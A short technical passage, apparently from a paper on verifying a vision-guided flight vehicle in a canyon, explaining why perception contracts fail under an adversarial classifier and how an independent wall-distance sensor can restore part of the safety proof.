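If an attacker can produce any label in any state, the only correct perception contract is one that allows every action everywhere. The library of flight laws by Tsai and colleagues allows any law to be chosen in any state, but each law still needs accurate measurements. The canyon vehicle cannot satisfy such a contract because forward flight is forbidden near the walls.

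A separate safeguard can restore part of the canyon proof. It uses an independent sensor to measure the heading and the distance to the walls, and blocks forward flight whenever the next 0.1 seconds would take the vehicle beyond $|d| = 0.5$ m. Turning on the spot does not change $d$, so in a straight canyon the modelled vehicle stays within those limits whatever the classifier outputs. The attacker can still make it spin or stop it from making progress. The proof also requires the independent sensor to be accurate and not to fail on the same metal wall, and the attacker must not be able to interfere with it.
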